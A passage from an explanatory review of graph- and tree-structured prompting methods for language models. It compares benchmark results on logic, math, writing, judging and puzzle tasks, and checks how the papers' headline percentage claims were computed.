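The version with code raised the score to 72.2%. PAL, in which the model answers by writing a program, scored 52.0%, and ToRA, in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and running code, scored 60.8%. The researchers reproduced both baselines themselves and got scores close to the published ones.

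Code and structure seem to have made each other more effective. Chain of thought scored 48.8%. PAL added 3.2 points to that and Cumulative Reasoning without code added 5.4, but Cumulative Reasoning with code added 23.4. One likely reason is that a PAL program has to solve the whole problem at once, while the model in Cumulative Reasoning can check one sub-question, read the output and adjust. ToRA, which also lets the model react to output, scored between PAL and Cumulative Reasoning with code. But the prompts differ in several other ways, including the hints and preliminary notes that only Cumulative Reasoning requires.

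The paper presents many of its gains as relative improvements, which look bigger than the differences in points:

| Claim | Scores | Difference in points | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% better on the hardest MATH problems | 22.4% to 32.1% | 9.7 | about 13 of 134 |
| 38.9% better than PAL on MATH | 52.0% to 72.2% | 20.2 | 101 of 500 |
| 66.8% better than PAL on the hardest MATH problems | 31.3% to 52.2% | 20.9 | about 28 of 134 |
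| 18.8% better than ToRA on MATH | 60.8% to 72.2% | 11.4 | 57 of 500 |
| 24% better on the Game of 24 | 74% to 98% | 24 | 24 of 100 |

The last claim is in percentage points, and the relative figure would be 32%. The 43% holds only without progressive hints. With hints, Cumulative Reasoning led by 3.4 points on the hardest problems, and it scored lower on them than it had without hints (27.3% against 32.1%).

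### Working backward from the goal

Lei and colleagues tested their method, which works backward from the goal, on three tasks with GPT-4 in July 2023. The first was the Game of 24. The second was solving polynomial equations such as

$$3x^4 - 69x^3 - 1284x^2 - 4212x - 3888 = 0,$$

whose solutions are −9, −2 and 36. In the third, the model had to find a formula for a sequence from competition problems. In one example, $a_1 = 1$ and

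$$a_{n+1} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)a_n + \frac{n+1}{2^n}.$$

The sequence problem shows best how the method accumulates results. It took three rounds, and each round added something to the list of known facts:

1. Dividing the equation by $n+1$ gives $\frac{a_{n+1}}{n+1} = \frac{a_n}{n} + \frac{1}{2^n}$.
2. Writing $b_n$ for $\frac{a_n}{n}$ turns this into $b_{n+1} - b_n = \frac{1}{2^n}$.
3. From there, the model finds $b_n = 2 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$, and therefore $a_n = n\left(2 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\right)$.

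A result joins the list only if GPT-4 approves it in every one of the method's repeated checks. The researchers varied the number of these checks, and for two of the tasks they also tried giving GPT-4 a calculator or tools for manipulating formulas. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | Game of 24 | Polynomials | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 | 21 | 3 |
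| Tree of Thoughts | 74 | 25 | 17 |
| Backward graph, no checks | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| Backward graph, one check | 85 | 45 | 31 |
| Backward graph, five checks | 97 | 73 | 55 |
| Tree of Thoughts with tools | n/a | 65 | 42 |
| Backward graph with tools | n/a | 89 | 57 |

Without checks, the graph beat the tree by 3, 6 and 3 points. The five checks added 20, 42 and 35 points. As in the ablation of Cumulative Reasoning, most of the gain came from checking rather than from the structure of the reasoning. Giving the tree a calculator had a similar effect on polynomials, raising its score from 25% to 65%.

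Repeated checks help because a wrong step has to pass all of them. Suppose GPT-4 approves a correct step 95% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If the checks are independent, a correct step passes five in a row 77% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. If a correct step is rejected, the program can rebuild the graph and try again. In practice the checks aren't independent, since the same model reads the same step each time and may repeat the same mistake, so they catch fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

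The abstract's improvements over GPT-4 of "89.7%, 86%, and 56%" are percentage-point gains over direct prompting. The improvements of 23%, 24% and 15% over Tree of Thoughts are also in percentage points. The last two compare the versions with tools, which gives smaller leads than the 48 and 38 points without tools. The Game of 24 baselines come from the Tree of Thoughts paper. Lei and colleagues took their puzzles from the same website as that paper but don't say whether they used the same 100 puzzles.

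Many solutions to the Game of 24 don't involve a merge. The paper's worked example uses 6, 10, 12 and 13, and its solution is 13 − 10 = 3, then 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each step after the first combines the previous result with one of the original numbers, so the finished solution is a chain, even though a graph helped to find it.

### Where current models stand without a graph

Newer models do better on the logic benchmarks with plain prompts than GPT-4 did with Cumulative Reasoning. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five models, most of them small and cheap: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table compares the models' average scores with those Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-4. The two groups used different selections of problems, so small differences in score mean little.

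| Benchmark | GPT-4 with Cumulative Reasoning, 2023 | Five models in 2026, direct prompting | Five models in 2026, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 69.1% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 71.7% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 98.2% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

Four of the five models got every PrOntoQA problem right with direct prompting, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Scores on FOLIO are still below 100%, but faulty problems may account for some of the shortfall. If other FOLIO problems are faulty as often as those Zhang and colleagues reviewed (74 of 534, or 14%), even a perfect reasoner would score well below 100%.

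Canoğlu and Qara also tested a method close to Cumulative Reasoning with an exact verifier. In a single reply, the model lists derived statements, each citing the premises or earlier statements it rests on, and then gives a verdict. The statements form the same kind of directed acyclic graph as in Cumulative Reasoning. By itself, this format hardly helped. Its verdicts averaged 82.4% accuracy on FOLIO, against 80.9% for a chain of thought, and both averaged 65.0% on ProverQA, a harder set with six to nine reasoning steps.

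The researchers then had a theorem prover check every derivation and keep only those it could prove. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover used the premises and the surviving statements to try to prove the claim or its opposite. Accuracy rose to 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA. Across all the benchmarks, this step corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. So current models still answer "unknown" too often when the premises settle the question, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and an exact checker can correct many of those answers.

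Their significance tests also suggest that the small leads from 2023 could be due to chance. Their method beat Logic-LM, a system that translates the whole problem into formal logic for a solver, with every model on both FOLIO and ProverQA. Averaged over the five models, the leads of about five points were statistically significant, but only one of the ten individual comparisons was. Each set had around 200 problems, about as many as the sets on which Cumulative Reasoning led Tree of Thoughts by four problems or tied with it.

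Structured prompts don't help every model equally. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tests selection-inference, an older method that alternates between picking premises and drawing a conclusion from them, much like Cumulative Reasoning's proposer. On FOLIO, it raised the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 75.9% to 85.2% but lowered GPT-4o from 72.4% to 66.5%. On Multi-LogiEval, another logic benchmark, GPT-4o gained instead and DeepSeek-R1 lost.

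The latest Game of 24 scores without a graph come from *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the puzzles, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. On the easier half, Gemini and o3 both solved about 85%, but on the harder half Gemini fell to 65% and o3 to 22%. The puzzles differ from the 100 used in 2023, and newer models have since replaced all three. As with sorting, a short program makes the model's search unnecessary, since four numbers allow at most 3,888 sequences of operations.

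Researchers have largely moved on from the MATH benchmark to harder problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from different years on a common scale of mathematical ability. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is at −1.85, GPT-4o at −1.40 and the open model gpt-oss-120b at 0.32, so gpt-oss-120b's gain over GPT-4 is almost five times GPT-4o's. On problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports scores of 65.6% for GPT-5 and 80.0% for a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think. Neither model used a prompting graph written for the task.

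## How does splitting and merging work when the task is writing or judging text?

A model can write a story, draft a contract or judge someone else's reply in parts and then merge them, but text is harder to split than a list because each paragraph has to fit the others in content and tone. Lists, logic problems and number puzzles have right answers, so a few lines of code or an answer key can show whether a graph helped. Writing and judging tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually have a model rate the result.

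### Branch, solve, merge

Saha and colleagues built Branch-Solve-Merge from three prompts, which a short program sends to the same model in a fixed order. The branch prompt asks the model to split the task $x$ into sub-problems $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(k)}$. The model then solves each sub-problem in a separate call, without seeing the other parts, and returns a partial solution $y^{(i)}$. The merge prompt asks it to combine $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(k)}$ into one answer. None of the prompts includes worked examples.

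Here the model decides how to split each input and, in principle, into how many parts $k$, whereas in Graph of Thoughts the user decides. The prompts limit this choice considerably, since the judging prompt allows at most five parts and the story prompt always specifies two.

### A story from ten concepts

In the writing task, the model has to write a short story that uses ten given words, or "concepts". Saha and colleagues adapted it from CommonGen, a dataset in which the model writes one sentence from three or four concepts. The method takes four calls:

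1. One call divides the concepts into two groups and proposes a topic for the story.
2. Two calls each write a story on that topic, using one group of concepts.
3. One call fuses the two stories.

If the words included *boat*, *storm*, *rope*, *cake* and *candle*, for example, the model might put the first three in one group and the other two in the second, and choose a birthday at sea as the topic. The two half-stories share only this topic, so their characters and plots can differ, and the model has to reconcile them when it merges the halves.

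The researchers tested two sizes of Llama-2 on 100 sets of concepts. A concept counts as missing if no form of the word appears in the story.

| Method | Complete stories, 7B model | Concepts missing, 7B | Complete stories, 70B model | Concepts missing, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 15% | 17.3% | 22% | 27.2% |
| Topic first, then the story | 13% | 18.0% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Self-consistency | 19% | 16.6% | 24% | 20.1% |
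| Branch-Solve-Merge | 23% | 15.5% | 28% | 14.7% |

Choosing a topic first didn't help, so the gain must come from splitting the concepts. The "12%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the fall in missing concepts with the larger model, from 27.2% to 14.7%, which is the most favorable comparison in the table. With the smaller model, the fall is only 1.8 points. Compared with self-consistency, which here means sampling several stories and having the model pick the one that uses the most concepts, the fall is 5.4 points with the larger model and 1.1 with the smaller. The lead in complete stories is four in a hundred with either model, which could easily be due to chance.

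Saha and colleagues also traced where the larger model lost concepts. Of its 100 stories, 72 lacked at least one concept. In 60 of these, a half-story had already left one out, and in the other 12 the merge dropped one. If no merge restored a missing concept, about 40 pairs of half-stories were complete before merging, and the merge dropped a concept from 12 of them, or 30%.

Since most of the losses came before the merge, the researchers suggest splitting the concepts more finely. But four groups need three pairwise merges, and if each merge dropped a concept 30% of the time, only 34% of the stories would be complete, even if every part were flawless. It would probably be simpler to check each draft with a program, which can search a story for ten words just as it can count the digits in a list. The program could then prompt the model again whenever a word is missing.

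To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each fused story with one the larger model had written directly. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held both times. It preferred the fused story in 93% of cases. That margin is too large to be chance, but GPT-4 could have favored the fused stories for a reason other than quality, such as length, and it didn't compare them with stories from self-consistency. A story fused from two is probably longer than one written directly. In the same researchers' judging tests, when people preferred the shorter reply, GPT-4 failed to choose it 39% of the time.

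### Judging two replies

The second task is to decide which of two chatbot replies to a question is better, or whether they tie. Researchers often use models for this because human raters are slow and expensive. Branch-Solve-Merge does it in four steps:

1. **Branch.** The model reads the question, but not the replies, and lists up to five criteria with a short description of each. For a question about a trip to Hawaii, the criteria included relevance and clarity. For coding questions, they tend to include correctness, efficiency and readability.
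2. **Solve.** For each criterion, a separate call reads both replies and gives each one a score from 1 to 5, with an explanation.
3. **Merge.** Code adds up the scores, and the higher total wins. The researchers used this version, instead of the one in which the model writes the verdict, for all their reported results.
4. **Swap.** The program repeats the scoring with the replies in the opposite order. A reply wins only if it wins both times, and otherwise the verdict is a tie.

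Suppose reply A scores 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 on five criteria, and reply B scores 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5. B wins by 22 to 20. If A wins when the program shows B first, the final verdict is a tie. Scoring five criteria in both orders takes ten calls per pair, plus the call that writes the criteria.

The swap is there because model judges suffer from position bias, meaning that the verdict can depend on which reply comes first. The researchers measured this bias as the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order. They also measured how often the final verdict agreed with human experts. Their test set was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered the questions, which gives 300 pairs of replies per category. On the writing questions, Llama-2-70B did as follows as a judge:

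| Method | Agreement with people | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| One call, direct verdict | 43% | 52% |
| One call, a score for each reply | 45% | 30% |
| Criteria first, then all of them scored in one call | 43% | 43% |
| Self-consistency | 52% | 36% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 55% | 17% |

The criteria alone did not improve agreement, but scoring them in separate calls raised it by 12 points. Most of that gain seems to come from making more calls, since self-consistency gained nine points with as many samples as Branch-Solve-Merge had criteria. The remaining three points amount to nine pairs out of 300. Branch-Solve-Merge has a much clearer advantage in reducing position bias.

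The larger gains in the abstract, up to 26 points in agreement and up to 50 in position bias, come from a different category. These are the figures for all eight, again with Llama-2-70B:

| Questions | Agreement, direct verdict | Agreement, Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreement, GPT-4 direct | Position bias, direct verdict | Position bias, Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 43% | 55% | 59% | 52% | 17% |
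| Roleplay | 55% | 61% | 64% | 30% | 11% |
| Extraction | 40% | 55% | 71% | 71% | 31% |
| Reasoning | 47% | 57% | 64% | 38% | 20% |
| Coding | 47% | 61% | 61% | 52% | 26% |
| Math | 52% | 64% | 62% | 46% | 18% |
| Science (STEM) | 46% | 72% | 72% | 59% | 10% |
| Humanities | 46% | 67% | 73% | 59% | 18% |

Both headline figures come from the science questions, where the exact fall in position bias is 49 points. The two are probably connected, because every verdict that changes with the order of the pair becomes a tie. Llama-2-70B on its own must therefore have called at least 59% of the science pairs ties, which would lower its agreement with people if they usually had a preference.

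The abstract also says the method lets Llama-2 match or outperform GPT-4 on most domains, but measured by agreement, it does so on three of the eight (coding, math and science). For coding, reasoning and math, the judges also received a reference answer written by GPT-4, whether or not they used Branch-Solve-Merge. On 100 reasoning pairs without the reference answer, the method raised agreement only from 46% to 48%.

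The gain also depends on how the researchers count the experts' votes. The figures above count each vote separately. Measured against the majority vote instead, the gain on writing questions falls from 12 points to 5.

Other judges gained less than Llama-2-70B on the writing questions. Agreement rose by two points for Llama-2-7B, five for the open model Vicuna-33B and three for GPT-4, whose position bias hardly changed (17.3% to 17.0%). The method seems mainly to help unstable judges, and GPT-4 was already fairly stable.

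### Merging four contracts

The document-merging task of Besta and colleagues starts with the parts already separate. The input is four overlapping non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which one party promises to keep another's information secret. The model has to write a single agreement that keeps their content without repeating it. The plan has three steps:

1. Five calls each merge the four contracts, and the program keeps the best three attempts.
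2. Five calls each fuse those three into a new version, and the program keeps the best version so far.
3. Ten calls each try to improve that version, and the program keeps the best.

The model also scores each contract three times, rating it from 0 to 10 for redundancy, where 10 means that nothing repeats and 0 means that at least half the text does, and from 0 to 10 for how much information it retains. The program averages each rating and combines the averages $a$ and $b$ with a harmonic mean, $\frac{2ab}{a+b}$. Averages of 8 and 5 give 6.2, slightly below their ordinary average of 6.5. An average of 0 on either scale gives 0, so a contract that retains all the information but is very repetitive should score badly.

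In the run that Besta and colleagues print, the top-scoring attempt in the first step was the four contracts pasted one after another, almost word for word. GPT-3.5 rated its redundancy 5, 8 and 3, and its explanation for the 8 was that many sections repeat. One of the three retention ratings was a 9 instead of a 10 because the fines were supposedly missing, although the text includes all of them. The combined score was 6.87.

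The five fused versions in the second step scored between 5.62 and 6.60, so the program discarded them all. Two of the ten attempts at improvement did better than 6.87, and the best reached 7.78. That final contract has ten tidy clauses, but it also has several faults:

- It leaves out the clause that exempts information the recipient already knew or that is public.
- It leaves out the duty to return or destroy the information.
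- It sets the fine at $200,000 or $280,000 "depending on the agreement", and drops the $295,000 of the fourth contract.
- It no longer names the two companies that appear in two of the originals.
- It states the governing law twice.

GPT-3.5 rated this contract 8, 10 and 10 for retained information. The ratings for a single text also vary a lot (3 to 8 for redundancy with the pasted contracts), and the program keeps whichever version scores highest, so the winning score is probably partly luck. An exact scorer, like the one for sorting, doesn't have this problem.

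The full experiment used GPT-3.5 and 50 sets of contracts. Besta and colleagues report that the graph plan scored higher than every baseline and cost less than Tree of Thoughts, but they plot the results without giving figures in the text. Fricke and colleagues re-ran the plan on 50 sets, also with GPT-3.5, and got an average score of 8.4 at 6.9 cents per merged contract. A merge took 145 seconds with the calls in sequence and 32 seconds with independent calls in parallel.

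An optimizer then rewrote the prompt for the improvement step, with the model's own ratings as the target. The score rose to 8.8 and the cost fell to 5.9 cents. The original instruction was to add information and remove redundancy. The optimized one was to write a "succinct, informative, and harmonized summary", but a summary can't replace a contract. The new prompt may still produce better agreements, but the optimizer had only the model's ratings to go by.

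### Revising instead of merging

In the contract run, revising a draft raised the score, but fusing several drafts did not. An older writing task from the Tree of Thoughts paper also shows how much revision can help. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. In an example from Besta and colleagues' survey, one sentence is about doing a handstand and another is about space smelling of seared steak.

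The tree method writes five plans, takes five votes on which is best, then does the same with five passages based on the winning plan, and never merges. GPT-4 then rated the coherence of each passage from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 100 inputs:

| Method | Coherence, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 6.19 |
| Plan, then write (chain of thought) | 6.93 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7.56 |
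| Direct prompting, then up to five revisions | 7.67 |
| Tree of Thoughts, then revisions | 7.91 |

Revising a direct passage up to five times did slightly better than the whole tree, which takes 20 replies including the votes.

*T² of Thoughts* (2024) reuses the task with a scale of 0 to 100, because the original scale tended to inflate scores and gave many plans nearly the same score. GPT-4 gave direct prompting 62.3, chain of thought 64.8 and Tree of Thoughts 67.5. The order is unchanged, but Tree of Thoughts leads direct prompting by about 5 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 out of 10 before. Evidently the size of a gap in such ratings depends a good deal on how the prompt describes the scale.

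Yao and colleagues also had people compare passages, which the other experiments above did not. Some of the researchers read 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced which passage. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 similar. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Independent readers would have been better, but this result supports GPT-4's ranking of the two methods.

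### What merging does to prose

A merge that works only from earlier drafts can't correct their errors. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) studied this problem with court documents and books of more than 100,000 tokens. The usual method cuts the text into chunks, summarizes each one, and merges the summaries in rounds until one is left. If a summary contains an invented fact, later merges can pass it on and even amplify it.

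They addressed this by giving each merge some passages from the original text. With Llama 3.1 models, this improved nearly every automatic measure of accuracy and quality. The most reliable version kept the summaries and added the passages as supporting evidence. Replacing the summaries with passages raised the scores that compare the result with the source, as expected, since copied sentences are unlikely to contradict the source.

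The contract plan already follows this advice, since every merging and revising prompt includes the four original documents. The story merge in Branch-Solve-Merge doesn't, because Saha and colleagues define its input as just the two half-stories. Adding the list of ten concepts to that input might well prevent some of the losses.

Merged summaries of long documents rarely grow too long, which is an advantage over the main alternative of updating one running summary after each chunk. *BooookScore* (2023) describes how a running summary keeps growing because the model adds material and rarely removes any, so the program needs a separate prompt to compress it.

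Contradictions between parts are harder to prevent. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) describes risk reports in which every section looked fine on its own but page eight contradicted page three. A single model had written those reports, so splitting the work isn't the only cause. While building the system, the developers found that dividing the work among six agents helped and that giving all six access to one shared record helped more, but they ran no controlled comparison.

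Recent systems for writing long reports use similar methods. In *CogGen* (2026), the model writes several sections in parallel, all following a global outline that serves the same purpose as the shared topic in the story task but is more detailed. In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), separate agents each research and write a section, and an editing stage revises the assembled draft. No model call has to fuse everything into a new text, which should reduce the risk of losing detail.

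Some evidence suggests that writing long texts in parts improves them. When the *FS-Researcher* (2026) system wrote each report in one pass instead of section by section, its overall quality score fell from 52.8 to 47.6. The largest drop was in insight (8.8 points), and readability fell by 4.8. The experiment didn't test a merge, so it supports only the splitting.

Merging can also make texts too similar. *LLM Review* (2026) describes a method in which several agents write stories and comment on each other's drafts, but each revises its own story independently so that the stories don't converge.

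### What a model judge can show

Most of the writing scores above came from model judges, which studies from 2026 suggest are poor substitutes for human readers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model scores for the same human-written stories, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise, and statistically significant but weak for seven other qualities.

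Model judges seem to do better on criteria that can be checked against a list. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model judged literature reviews. The model's scores for coverage (whether a review includes the expected papers) correlated moderately with the experts' scores (0.55). It did worse on structure and on whether the evidence supported the claims. For overall usefulness, the experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but the model gave them an Elo rating of 310, far below the 2490 it gave reviews by GPT-5.2.

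By this standard, the retention score for contracts puts too much into a single number. A judge with a list of the original clauses could mark each one present or absent, and people could check its marks. Averaging repeated ratings, as Besta and colleagues did with the contracts, reduces random variation but can't correct a consistent bias.

A few people reading a few dozen texts may also be unable to tell whether merging improved the writing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored 30 Korean essays by students and four models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points, but they disagreed about which model wrote best. Tests of merging usually compare two texts by the same model, so the differences are probably small.

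## Can the model design the graph itself?

In the original Graph of Thoughts, a person writes the plan for each type of task, so a question that nobody planned for has no graph. Riesen and von Niederhäusern add that a fixed plan can't react when the model gives a bad reply.

Researchers have tried three ways to plan the graph automatically. The model can split the question into sub-questions as it goes, a separate controller can pick one operation after another, or the model can list which steps depend on each other so that software can run the independent steps in parallel. All three have beaten a single direct prompt on some benchmarks. On larger problems, though, the automatic plans often did worse than a hand-made plan or an ordinary scheduling program.

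### A new graph for each hard sub-question

Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, let the model build the graph one layer at a time:

1. The model reads the question and writes a few sub-questions, along with a short strategy for the layer.
2. Another call judges whether each sub-question is complex. The model answers simple ones directly. For a complex one, the program starts the whole procedure again in a nested graph and uses the answer that comes out.
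3. The model reads the graph so far and writes the next layer of sub-questions, with arrows from the earlier answers that each one needs, so a sub-question can merge several answers.
4. When the model marks a sub-question as final, the program returns its answer. If the layers run out first, the model writes a closing question based on the whole graph and answers that.

The researchers allowed three layers, three sub-questions per layer and one level of nesting. Even with these limits, one question can require up to 91 answers. Each of the nine top-level sub-questions can have a nested graph of nine more sub-questions and a closing answer, which makes 90 answers, and the final answer brings the total to 91. Writing sub-questions and judging complexity take additional calls.

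The paper's worked example is from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. A quasar's light peaks at about 790 nanometres and drops sharply at shorter wavelengths, and the task is to find its distance from Earth, given the expansion rate and make-up of the universe. The textbook solution recognizes the peak as a hydrogen line emitted at 121.6 nanometres. The light has therefore stretched by a factor of 6.5, which means a redshift $z$ of 5.5, and the distance is

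$$D = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^{5.5}\frac{dz}{\sqrt{0.3(1+z)^3+0.7}} \approx 8 \text{ gigaparsecs.}$$

The model began with three sub-questions. It classified one of them, "flux and distance analysis", as complex and worked through it in a two-layer nested graph. The second layer of the main graph had a single sub-question, which merged the three answers. The model classified this one as complex too and opened another nested graph, which repeated some of the titles from the first. The last layer gave the answer, 8 gigaparsecs.

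The answer is correct, but the final text contains no redshift or calculation. It refers to a "consensus" and the typical distances of similar quasars, so a reader can't tell whether the model solved the problem or picked the most plausible option. Pandey and colleagues consider it unlikely that the second nested graph repeated the first, because it had the first one's answer as input. Still, merging three short answers may not have needed its own graph.

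These are the scores with GPT-4o mini, in percent. The third column shows an earlier method by the same group, in which the model guides itself through a dialogue with little branching.

| Benchmark | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Self-guided dialogue | Adaptive Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, answer options shuffled | 37.4 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 49.5 |
| GPQA, options in original order | 54.6 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 55.1 |
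| HotpotQA | 72 | 75 | 76 | 80 |
| MoreHopQA | 55 | 63 | 70 | 72 |
| HybridQA | 68 | 64 | 77 | 84 |
| Small crosswords, words correct | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Game of 24, 20 hardest puzzles | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |

The gain on shuffled GPQA is 24 questions out of 198, which is probably too large to be luck. In the original order, the correct option always comes first. Direct prompting scores 17 points higher in that order than on the shuffled version, apparently because the model favors the first option, and the graph adds only one correct answer.

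The "46.2%" in the abstract is GPT-4o's relative gain over direct prompting on the shuffled questions, where its score rose 18.2 points, from 39.4% to 57.6%. The paper gives no chain-of-thought score for this model. Pandey and colleagues compare the gain to those of other models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, but the models and baselines differ, so the similar percentages don't mean much.

HotpotQA, MoreHopQA and HybridQA contain questions that require several facts. The scores in the table come from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On HybridQA, the judge's score rose by 16 points with the graph, while the share of exact matches fell from 55% with direct prompting to 45%. Exact matching is too strict, since it rejects "16 December, 1770" when the answer key has "12-16-1770". But GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers, so its scores may be too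 high. A third measure, based on word overlap, hardly changed (68.4 and 67.8).

On crosswords, the graph only matched the dialogue method, and the researchers acknowledge that any sufficiently persistent method might do as well. The clearest evidence for the graph is the Game of 24, where it solved ten puzzles against five, but the sample was only 20 puzzles.

The method also uses many tokens. *RouteGoT* (2026) describes a system that chooses how to process each sub-question separately. On average, it was 8.1 points more accurate than structured methods such as Adaptive Graph of Thoughts and wrote 79.1% fewer output tokens. The paper attributes Adaptive Graph of Thoughts' heavy token use to repeated graph runs with long prompts that contain a lot of copied earlier text. These results suggest that much of the depth in the structured methods was unnecessary.

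### A controller that picks the next operation

The program can leave the problem-solving calls as they are and let a controller decide which one comes next, instead of having the model write sub-questions. ARIES (Gimenes and colleagues), the method in *Learn to Think* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and Reinforced Graph of Thoughts (Riesen and von Niederhäusern) do this in quite different ways.

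| | ARIES | Learn to Think | Reinforced Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | a language model | a language model and a small neural network | small neural networks only |
| What it sees | every thought and arrow, and past actions | the current thought and the one before it | the size of the problem, the plan so far, past actions and whether the last operation succeeded |
| What it can do | split, solve, repair, discard, merge | stop, continue, finish, go back; set the number of branches and the randomness | add a layer of one operation, remove the last layer, stop |
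| Training | none | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning on a simulated model |

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more.

In ARIES, the controller's prompt describes the problem, explains what each action requires and does, and lists the graph and the actions taken so far. The controller has to review that history before it proposes the next action. Because its choices vary from one reply to the next, the program queries it five times and takes the most common proposal. In one example, the problem is to write code that finds the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string. The controller splits the problem into smaller functions, has each one written, and then requests a repair for the one that fails its tests.

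Gimenes and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of Python problems with test cases, using the largest Llama 3.1 model:

| Method | Problems solved | Calls spent on tuning | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 77.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed plan, a quarter of the tuning | 66.3% | 1,160 | 34.8 |
| Fixed plan, half of the tuning | 67.5% | 2,368 | 24.3 |
| Fixed plan, full tuning | 60.1% | 4,742 | 8.2 |
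| ARIES | 89.0% | 0 | 5.3 |

The "29% higher accuracy" in the abstract is the gap, in percentage points, between ARIES and the weakest fixed plan. All three fixed plans did worse than a single call, probably because they split every problem, including short functions that the model can write in one go. ARIES beat the single call by 11.6 points.

That gain may have little to do with the graph. The researchers measured that a repair fixes faulty code 29% of the time. If a program ran the tests on a direct answer and allowed up to two repairs, it would solve about

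$$0.774 + 0.226 \times (1 - 0.71^2) \approx 0.89$$

of the problems, which is the score ARIES reached. The calculation assumes that the repair rate is the same for every problem and every attempt, but it shows how far testing and repairing could go without any splitting.

The reported average of 5.3 calls is doubtful too. With five votes per step, even a problem solved in one step takes six calls, so the average can't include all the votes. The 35% reduction in calls that the paper reports over the fully tuned plan is therefore uncertain. But ARIES needed no tuning calls, while the fixed plans needed more than a thousand for this benchmark alone.

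On longer lists, the controller failed badly. These are the mean errors in sorting, again with the largest model:

| List length | Direct prompting | Best of the three tuned plans | ARIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 | 32.74 |

Merging caused 86% of the controller's errors on lists of 64 numbers and 68% on lists of 128. A hand-made plan specifies how many merges to run and in what order, while the controller has to work this out again for every list. The smaller, 70-billion-parameter model was a worse controller. It averaged 1.29 errors on lists of 32, more than with any of the tuned plans but fewer than with direct prompting.

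In **Learn to Think**, the model first writes its own instructions from the task description, including a format for each step, three worked examples and the criteria for judging a step. It then decides whether to drop each new thought, continue from it, accept it as the answer, or go back to its parent. A small network that processes graphs sets the number of branches and the model's sampling settings for the next step.

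Every new thought continues exactly one earlier thought, so the method never merges thoughts. It searches a tree in the terms used for the other methods, although Gao and colleagues call its record of thoughts a graph.

With GPT-4o, the method beat all the others on Sudoku, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and the Game of 24. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved. "Without task prompts" means that the researchers removed the instructions written for the specific puzzle.

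| Method | Game of 24 | Game of 24 without task prompts | 4×4 Sudoku | 4×4 Sudoku without task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 70.5 | 48.1 | 72.3 | 34.6 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 72.3 | 48.2 | 72.4 | 37.7 |
| Learn to Think, no trained network | 77.5 | 77.5 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Learn to Think | 80.4 | 80.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The big drops for the older methods show how much they depend on a person's instructions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Learn to Think still has instructions and worked examples, which the model wrote for itself. Testing Tree of Thoughts or Graph of Thoughts with the same text in their prompts would show how much of the gain comes from the instructions and how much from the controller.

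The trained network contributed little to accuracy, about three points on the Game of 24. Its main effect was to reduce the average number of thoughts per puzzle from 46.6 to 36.1. The reward may explain this. A thought that presents a final result earns 100 points and any other thought 0 to 10, according to the model's own rating. As described, the 100 points don't depend on whether the result is correct, so the reward favors finishing quickly. (The network's input is also puzzling. It is supposed to use the language model's internal values, which OpenAI's public interface to GPT-4o doesn't provide.)

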